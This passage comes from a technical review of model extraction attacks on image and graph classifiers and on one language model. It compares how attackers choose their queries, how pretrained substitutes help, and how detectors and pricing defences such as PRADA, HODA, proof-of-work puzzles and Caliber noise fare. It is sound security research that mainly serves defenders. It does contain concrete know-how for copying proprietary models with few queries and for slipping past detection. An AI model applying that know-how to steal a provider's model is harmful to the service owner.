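The comparison lacks a substitute that chooses its queries but isn't pretrained. ActiveThief tested such a substitute on CIFAR-10, with a different target model and unmatched photographs, and each of its query-selection rules gained a point or less on average. If that result carries over, the interaction between pretraining and query selection is also small.

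Selection had more effect when the attacker had no real images and used synthetic ones from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The next table shows by how many percentage points DeepFool with k-centre changed the pretrained ResNet-18's fidelity for three targets.

| Queries | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target, random start | ResNet-34 target, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +1.1 |
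| 5,000 | −0.2 | +3.1 | −2.2 |
| 10,000 | +3.3 | +5.2 | +5.0 |
| 20,000 | +1.2 | +2.6 | +4.5 |

The average gain was below half a point at the two smaller budgets, but 4.5 points with 10,000 queries and 2.8 with 20,000. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that a substitute trained on a small first batch can't yet rank the remaining images well. This agrees with Bengar's finding that active learning helps a pretrained model only when labels are plentiful. The generated images may also have contained many near-duplicates, which k-centre avoids selecting. For example, the prompt "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour until the researchers named particular kinds of bird in the prompt.

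### Right answers and shared mistakes

Nearly all of the gain from pretraining came from images that the target classified correctly. Oliynyk and colleagues report joint accuracy, the share of test images that both models get right. Subtracting it from fidelity leaves the images on which both models make the same mistake, so the share of the target's errors that the substitute repeats is

$$\frac{\text{fidelity}-\text{joint accuracy}}{1-\text{target accuracy}}.$$

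The ResNet-34 target in the first table misclassified 6.39% of the test images. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the pretrained substitute repeated 41% of those errors and the one without pretraining repeated 32%. This difference accounts for about half a point of the total 31-point gain in fidelity.

With 45,000 queries, the order reversed. The pretrained substitute repeated 30% of the target's errors, compared with 48% for the one without pretraining. The pattern was the same for the SimpleNet target. But when the target had also started from ImageNet weights, both substitutes repeated 44% of its errors. Features learned from ImageNet probably help the substitute correctly classify some inputs that a target without those features gets wrong.

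A substitute can therefore have a higher fidelity score and still copy the target's mistakes less accurately. Joint accuracy is not reported for the experiments with optimised queries, so it isn't clear whether choosing queries well would help with this.

The benefit of pretraining the substitute also depended on the target's initial weights. With 45,000 generated images, the pretrained substitute led SimpleNet by 9 points when the ResNet-34 target started from random weights and by 23 points when it started from ImageNet weights. Experiments by Liu, Sakuma and colleagues with shared checkpoints are consistent with this.

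### Ten queries to a graph network

The choice of queries matters more when the attacker can make only ten. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. These networks combine each node's data with that of its neighbours. The target returned hard labels, and the attacker had the whole graph but could query only ten nodes.

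The attack trains an encoder on the unlabelled graph by self-supervised learning. It then groups the nodes' features into ten clusters with K-means and queries the node nearest each cluster's centre. Finally, it freezes the encoder and trains a small head on the ten answers.

The table gives average fidelity over three runs for one substitute architecture. For the first column of results, the attacker trained the whole substitute on ten random answers, without pretraining.

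| Dataset | No pretraining, random queries | Pretrained, random queries | Pretrained, K-means queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 45.7% | 56.8% | 72.5% |
| Citeseer | 41.1% | 57.6% | 72.4% |
| Pubmed | 67.5% | 72.7% | 80.1% |

Pretraining added 11 points on average, and K-means added another 13. With two other architectures, pretraining added about as much, but K-means added only 8 points with one and less than 2 with the other. These averages are uncertain because some results varied by several points between runs.

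Part of the gain attributed to pretraining could come from freezing the encoder, since ten answers are far too few to train a whole network. The extraction experiments lack a control that uses a frozen encoder with random weights. Podhajski and colleagues cite earlier results that include this control, but for ordinary classification on the same three datasets. There, a self-supervised encoder beat the random one by 7 to 13 points of accuracy, so pretraining itself probably accounts for much of the gain.

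The K-means gain also depends partly on pretraining, because the clusters come from the pretrained features. But K-means helped without any pretraining in a second set of experiments, where the target had to classify nodes it had never seen and the attacker used a frozen encoder with random weights and 100 queries. It raised fidelity by 2 to 6 points on all five datasets. Random encoders work surprisingly well on graphs because even an untrained network mixes each node's data with its neighbours' data. The same approach would probably work much less well on photographs.

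K-means also covered more classes than random sampling when queries were few, but the difference disappeared as the query budget grew. This is consistent with larger random samples being less likely to miss a class.

The extended version of the paper, *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025), compares several selection rules, including entropy, which did very badly by comparison. The table lists their fidelity beside the results for random queries.

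| Rule | Cora | Physics | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 87.8% | 74.5% |
| Entropy | 34.6% | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Margin | 54.0% | 83.4% | 76.1% |
| k-centre | 62.4% | 77.8% | 55.0% |
| K-means | 72.5% | 92.7% | 79.2% |

The paper doesn't give the query limits for its comparison of selection rules. They were probably the same as in the main experiments, ten for Cora and 100 for the other two datasets, because the K-means result for CS is identical in both. If so, the attacker scored 16 to 34 points lower when choosing queries by entropy than when choosing them at random. k-centre also did much worse than random choice on two of the datasets, so spreading out the queries isn't enough by itself. This is probably because k-centre often picks outliers, while K-means picks typical nodes.

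### Spreading queries across contrastive features

An attack on image classifiers called SSLExtraction also replaces entropy with a rule based on the encoder's features. Luan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack*, pretrain a ResNet-50 with SimCLR and look for the set *S* of images whose features are farthest apart in total:

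$$\max_S \sum_{\{i,j\}\subset S} \lVert h_i-h_j\rVert.$$

Finding the best set exactly is impractical for large pools, so the attack approximates it:

1. Start with one random image, and keep adding the image with the greatest total distance from those already chosen.
2. Add one more image at random.
3. Remove the image that contributes least to the total distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a hundred times.

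Maximising the total distance between queries doesn't guarantee that they cover the feature space with little redundancy, although Luan and colleagues say they do. Suppose the features are numbers between 0 and 1 and the attacker can send four queries. Even spacing gives a total distance of 3.33, while two queries at 0 and two at 1 give 4. The rule therefore selects two pairs of duplicates and leaves the middle empty. The effect may be weaker with thousands of features, but the rule still favours extreme images over typical ones.

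With 10,000 hard-label queries, SSLExtraction produced a substitute with 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87% for the target. It beat ActiveThief and two other attacks by more than 15 points. All the substitutes were ResNet-50s, but the paper doesn't state that the rival attacks started from the same pretrained encoder, and it describes the setting as training from scratch, so the lead can't be attributed to the selection rule. An ablation that removes self-supervised learning doesn't separate the encoder's effect on initialization from its effect on selection, because the substitute then starts from random weights and the rule has to compare raw pixels.

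Another experiment in the paper nearly isolates the effect of query selection. Luan and colleagues started from a random set of images instead of the greedy one and varied the number of repetitions, each of which replaces at most one image. After ten repetitions, at least 490 of 500 queries are still the original random ones, so this setup is close to a pretrained encoder with random queries. It reached 61.9% accuracy with 500 queries and 72.5% with 5,000. The full selection method reached 65.4% and 74.0%, so selection added about 3.5 points at the smaller budget and 1.5 at the larger one.

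Changing the encoder had a much larger effect than changing how queries were selected. With 500 queries, accuracy was 58.1% after pretraining with a later version of MoCo, 65.4% with SimCLR and 72.2% with BYOL, which, like SimSiam, uses no negatives. This 14-point range is four times the gain from selection, though Luan and colleagues call the differences between these methods minimal. Pretraining on CIFAR-10 images instead of ImageNet photographs raised accuracy from 67.2% to 83.2%, but in that case the attacker may also have drawn the queries from CIFAR-10.

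Pretraining also accounts for most of the gain in other extraction studies. Genç gained 36 points of accuracy from it with 250 queries and no entropy rule, and contrastive learning accounted for 13 of the 16 points gained in SwiftThief's ablation. None of these studies tests self-supervised pretraining and entropy-based sampling both separately and together, so how much entropy-based sampling alone contributes to the attack by Zhao and colleagues has not been measured.

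## What defenders can see and charge for

The company that runs the target sees only an account, the images it sends and when they arrive. It can't see the pretraining, which happens on the attacker's own computers. An attack with fewer queries leaves less data, but usually still enough to analyse. Zhao and colleagues sent between 240 and 4,000 queries in their commercial tests, and some detectors can produce a result after 100.

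The choice of queries may also reveal an attacker, because entropy-based sampling favours images that are hard to classify. Zhao and colleagues thought detection was the most likely countermeasure to attacks like theirs, but they didn't test their attack against any defence. They warned Microsoft and Clarifai before the experiments and reported the results to both afterwards.

### Distances between queries

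Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, look for attackers who make new queries by altering old ones. Their detector works on one account at a time:

1. When an image arrives, measure its distance to the nearest stored image that the target put in the same class.
2. After more than 100 distances, discard the outliers.
3. Test how closely the rest follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).
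4. Raise an alarm if the fit is worse than a set threshold.

Distances between ordinary images tend to follow a bell curve. The attack by Papernot and colleagues shifts images by a fixed amount, so many of the distances between its images are nearly the same. Against a digit classifier, the attack switched from real to altered images after 100 queries. PRADA detected it at query 120 and raised no false alarms on digits. Road signs were harder because a car approaching a sign takes many similar pictures of it. The threshold that detected every attack on the road-sign classifier also produced many false alarms on these sequences.

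PRADA is much worse at detecting attacks that use real photographs. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) simulated attackers who sent random CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and PRADA caught 4.4% of these attackers after 500 queries. *D-ADD* (2025) also found PRADA insensitive to this kind of attack. Juuti and colleagues tested neither entropy-based sampling nor a pretrained substitute.

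SEAT, a later detector, uses an encoder trained to recognise similar images and closes accounts that send too many of them. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) explains that SEAT relies on extraction queries differing from ordinary ones in how they resemble one another. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues consider it ineffective against natural images that don't resemble each other. It may detect entropy-based batches more easily, since they can contain many near-duplicates, but Zhao and colleagues discuss SEAT without testing it on their queries. An honest customer who sends successive video frames could presumably trigger it too.

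### How hard the queries are

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' detector, HODA, uses the fact that a network learns some images earlier in training than others. The owner saves copies of the target at several points during training, numbers them in order from 0, and runs every query through all of them. A query's hardness is the number of the first copy whose predicted class matches that of every later copy. If five copies predict "wolf", "husky", "wolf", "wolf", "wolf", the hardness is 2, and if all five predict "husky", it is 0.

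HODA then measures the distance between the account's mix of hardness values and the normal mix as 1 minus their correlation. Suppose 70%, 12%, 8%, 6% and 4% of normal queries have hardness 0 to 4. An account with 64%, 16%, 8%, 7% and 5% is at a distance of 0.003. An account with 15%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 25% is at 1.64. On CIFAR-10, with five copies and 100 queries, the alarm threshold was 0.044.

The table shows the share of simulated accounts that each detector flagged on a CIFAR-10 target.

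| Detector | Queries seen | Honest users | Altered images | CIFAR-100 photographs | TinyImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 500 | 0.05% | 96.7% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| HODA, 5 copies | 100 | 0.01% | 100% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| HODA, 11 copies | 100 | 0.02% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The honest users in the table sent CIFAR-10 test images, which resemble the training data more closely than most customers' pictures would. HODA flagged 5.27% of honest users when they instead sent STL-10 photographs of the same kinds of object. At that rate, 10,000 such customers and ten attackers would produce 527 false alarms and at most ten real ones. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues report that a higher threshold cuts the false alarms almost to zero while detecting almost as many attackers. HODA also needs 5 or 11 predictions per query instead of one, though the copies can run in parallel.

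The attackers in these tests chose photographs at random, so HODA's success doesn't show that it would catch entropy-based sampling. It might, because hard images lie mostly at the borders between classes, and images that are hard for one network tend to be hard for another (the correlation was about 0.78 on CIFAR-10 and 0.69 on CIFAR-100). A substitute that is uncertain for the same reasons as the target would therefore pick hard images, even from matched proxy data. Pretraining could strengthen this tendency by making the substitute's uncertainty better reflect how hard an image is.

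Detectors of this kind otherwise have difficulty with proxy data that match the training data. *FDINet* (2023) also relies on attackers' queries having different features from the training data, but in some of Zhao and colleagues' tests the proxy data were the training data.

Pretraining also gives an attacker a more accurate substitute by the time an alarm is raised. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues took substitutes with no pretraining and trained them on the 100 answers an attacker would have when HODA flagged the account. These substitutes reached only 17% to 18% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Genç's pretrained substitute reached 85% with 250 answers, although its proxy data matched the target's task. An alarm after 100 queries may therefore come too late to prevent a useful copy.

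### Charging by information

Dziedzic and colleagues make each customer's computer do some computation before it receives an answer. The amount of computation depends on how much the account's queries have revealed about the model so far.

1. The service estimates how much information the new queries reveal and adds this to the account's total.
2. It compares the total with what an honest user would have reached after the same number of queries.
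3. It sets a puzzle whose difficulty rises with the difference.
4. The customer's computer solves the puzzle, and the service checks the solution and releases the answer.

The puzzle is to find a string that, when added to one chosen by the service, produces a hash (a scrambled output) that starts with *k* zero bits. This takes about $2^k$ attempts, so each extra zero bit doubles the work, but the service can check a solution by computing one hash.

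To estimate the information, the service trains 50 to 250 extra models on separate parts of its training data and lets them vote on each query. If they agree, the answer depends little on any one part of the data and the charge is low. The calculation adds random noise to the votes and estimates the probability that the noise changes the winner:

$$\frac12\sum_{i\neq i^*}\mathrm{erfc}\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\right),$$

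where $n_i$ is the number of votes for class *i*, $i^*$ is the winning class, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and erfc is a function that falls from 1 towards 0 as the winner's lead grows. With 50 models and $\sigma=2$, a vote of 45 to 5 gives practically zero, while 26 to 24 gives 0.24. The customer still receives the target's ordinary answer, without noise.

The next table shows how many times longer it took to obtain all the answers with the puzzles than without them. MixMatch used 8,000 queries on each target.

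| Target | Honest user | Random unmatched photographs | MixMatch with matched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (10,000 queries) | 1.14 | 289 | 1.14 |
| House numbers (24,000 queries) | 1.03 | 40 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 (9,000 queries) | 1.23 | 161 | 1.24 |

Honest users waited up to 23% longer, well within the limit of twice the original time that Dziedzic and colleagues had set. However, these users sent images from the target's own task. A customer with unusual images would wait longer, and one with unusually clear images might too, because the formula adds time for a difference in either direction. For the service, estimating the information made a batch of 64 images take two to nine times as long to process.

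The attackers with matched images faced no higher charge than honest users. A second way of estimating the information raised the total time for a 1,000-query MixMatch attack on CIFAR-10 only from 7.2 to 9.0 seconds.

### Small budgets and rising prices

Zhao and colleagues dismiss proof-of-work because their attack uses so few queries. But this scheme demands more work for queries that reveal more information, and entropy-based sampling is meant to select informative queries. Their argument would be a good one if every query required the same amount of work, since one second per answer adds only half an hour to 1,800 queries.

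Dziedzic and colleagues tested entropy-based sampling using substitutes trained from random weights. On digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, entropy-based queries revealed about as much as random ones by their measure. On small images of clothes they revealed less, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between the substitute's uncertainty and the service's estimate. On ImageNet, entropy-based and random queries were easy to tell apart. The researchers didn't test a pretrained substitute, which might be uncertain about more of the same images as the service's models and so be charged more.

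Even when the scheme recognises an attack, the work required in the tests takes little time if the attacker makes few queries. Attackers with unmatched photographs needed between 1.4 and 2.9 seconds per answer on average, so 1,800 answers would take 42 to 86 minutes, much less than the time needed to pretrain an encoder. Requiring seven more zero bits would multiply the work by 128 and raise the total to between four and eight days, but an honest customer mistaken for an attacker would then wait three to six minutes for each answer.

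So Zhao and colleagues are right about the amounts of work that Dziedzic and colleagues tested, but not about proof-of-work in general. Requiring more work could deter a small attack if the service can tell the attacker's queries from honest ones. On the evidence so far, it often can't when the proxy data match the target's task, which is also when contrastive pretraining helps most. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the work for each query separately, so that a revealing query requires a lot of work even from a new account, but they leave this for future research.

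### Coarser and altered answers

A service can also make each answer less useful by returning only the top class, known as a hard label. In tests by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues with 50,000 random TinyImageNet photographs, hard labels lowered the substitute's fidelity from 80.2% to 72.4% on a CIFAR-10 target and from 64.9% to 34.6% on a CIFAR-100 target. SwiftThief also lost accuracy with hard labels.

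These substitutes were not pretrained, and hard labels may hinder a pretrained substitute less. Oliynyk and colleagues trained a pretrained substitute that reached 82.5% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 hard labels. Returning only hard labels also deprives honest customers of the probabilities, which a moderation team might use to send doubtful pictures to a human.

Some defences keep the top class and distort the other probabilities. As *D-ADD* points out, this gives almost no protection against attacks that use only the top class. Others return wrong classes for queries that look unfamiliar, which lowers accuracy for honest customers with unusual pictures. Zhao and colleagues also mention a defence that adds noise only to answers near the target's class boundaries, where entropy-based sampling is meant to query. They didn't test this defence, and it would give noisier answers to honest users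 with ambiguous images.

### Noise for suspicious accounts

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) proposes adding noise to the class scores returned to a flagged account, a milder response than closing it. The provider chooses how accurate that account's answers should be, and the method calculates how much noise to add. Other accounts receive normal answers.

The right amount of noise depends on how far apart a model's scores usually are. Caliber measures the gap between the top two scores on a set of test inputs, takes the median gap *S*, and expresses the noise variance $\sigma^2$ as $v=\sigma^2/S^2$. It then fits a curve for accuracy, rescaled so that 1 is normal and 0 is guessing:

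$$\tilde A(v)=c+\frac{1-c}{1+(v/v_{50})^p}.$$

The constants *c*, $v_{50}$ and *p* come from fitting the curve to the model's accuracy at different noise levels. Solving for *v* gives the noise level needed for any chosen accuracy. Across 25 combinations of image model and dataset, the actual accuracy differed from the chosen one by 1.1% on average.

Wang and colleagues then trained substitutes from random weights on 25,000 noisy answers from a CIFAR-100 target. The table gives accuracy.

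| | No noise | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's answers | 64.0% | 60.7% | 54.3% | 47.2% |
| ResNet-56 substitute | 59.7% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 49.3% |
| VGG-16 substitute | 60.1% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 51.5% |

Mild noise hardly protected the target. Strong noise lowered the substitutes' accuracy by 9 to 10 points, but they were still more accurate than the answers they had learned from, because training on many images averages out some of the errors.

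An attacker can also average out the noise by querying the same image repeatedly, if the noise is different each time. In a separate run, 16 answers per image restored the substitute to 60.4%, almost the same as without the defence. Zhao and colleagues copied an NSFW filter for $2.16, and sixteen times as many queries would cost about $35, so price alone is a weak deterrent. A provider can prevent the averaging by adding the same noise to every answer for a given image, which held the substitute at 50.3%.

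Wang and colleagues expect entropy-based sampling to do badly against Caliber, though they didn't test this. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 on each score reverses the order of two scores 36% of the time if they are 1 apart, but only 4% of the time if they are 5 apart. On CIFAR-100, strong noise changed 42.6% of the predicted classes overall and 72.8% among the fifth of images with the smallest gaps between scores. If entropy-based sampling picks those images, nearly three quarters of the answers will be wrong.

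Honest users are affected only if the provider flags them by mistake. At the strong setting, these users get about three quarters of the normal accuracy, and those who use the full scores notice the noise at milder settings. That is better than losing the account, so providers can flag accounts more readily, which Wang and colleagues count as an advantage. But more honest users could then receive noisy answers. Wang and colleagues advise providers to check whether the detector affects some groups of users more than others, and not to use the noise where safety depends on the answers.

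They tested pretrained substitutes only with language models. The target, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, answered 12,042 multiple-choice questions, and three smaller Qwen2.5 models learned from its scores. Without noise, the three gained 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 points of accuracy. Under strong noise, the smallest gained 2.3 points, while the other two ended slightly below their starting accuracy. The noise removed most of what the target's answers had added, but the largest substitute still scored 62.9%, nearly all of it from its own pretraining.
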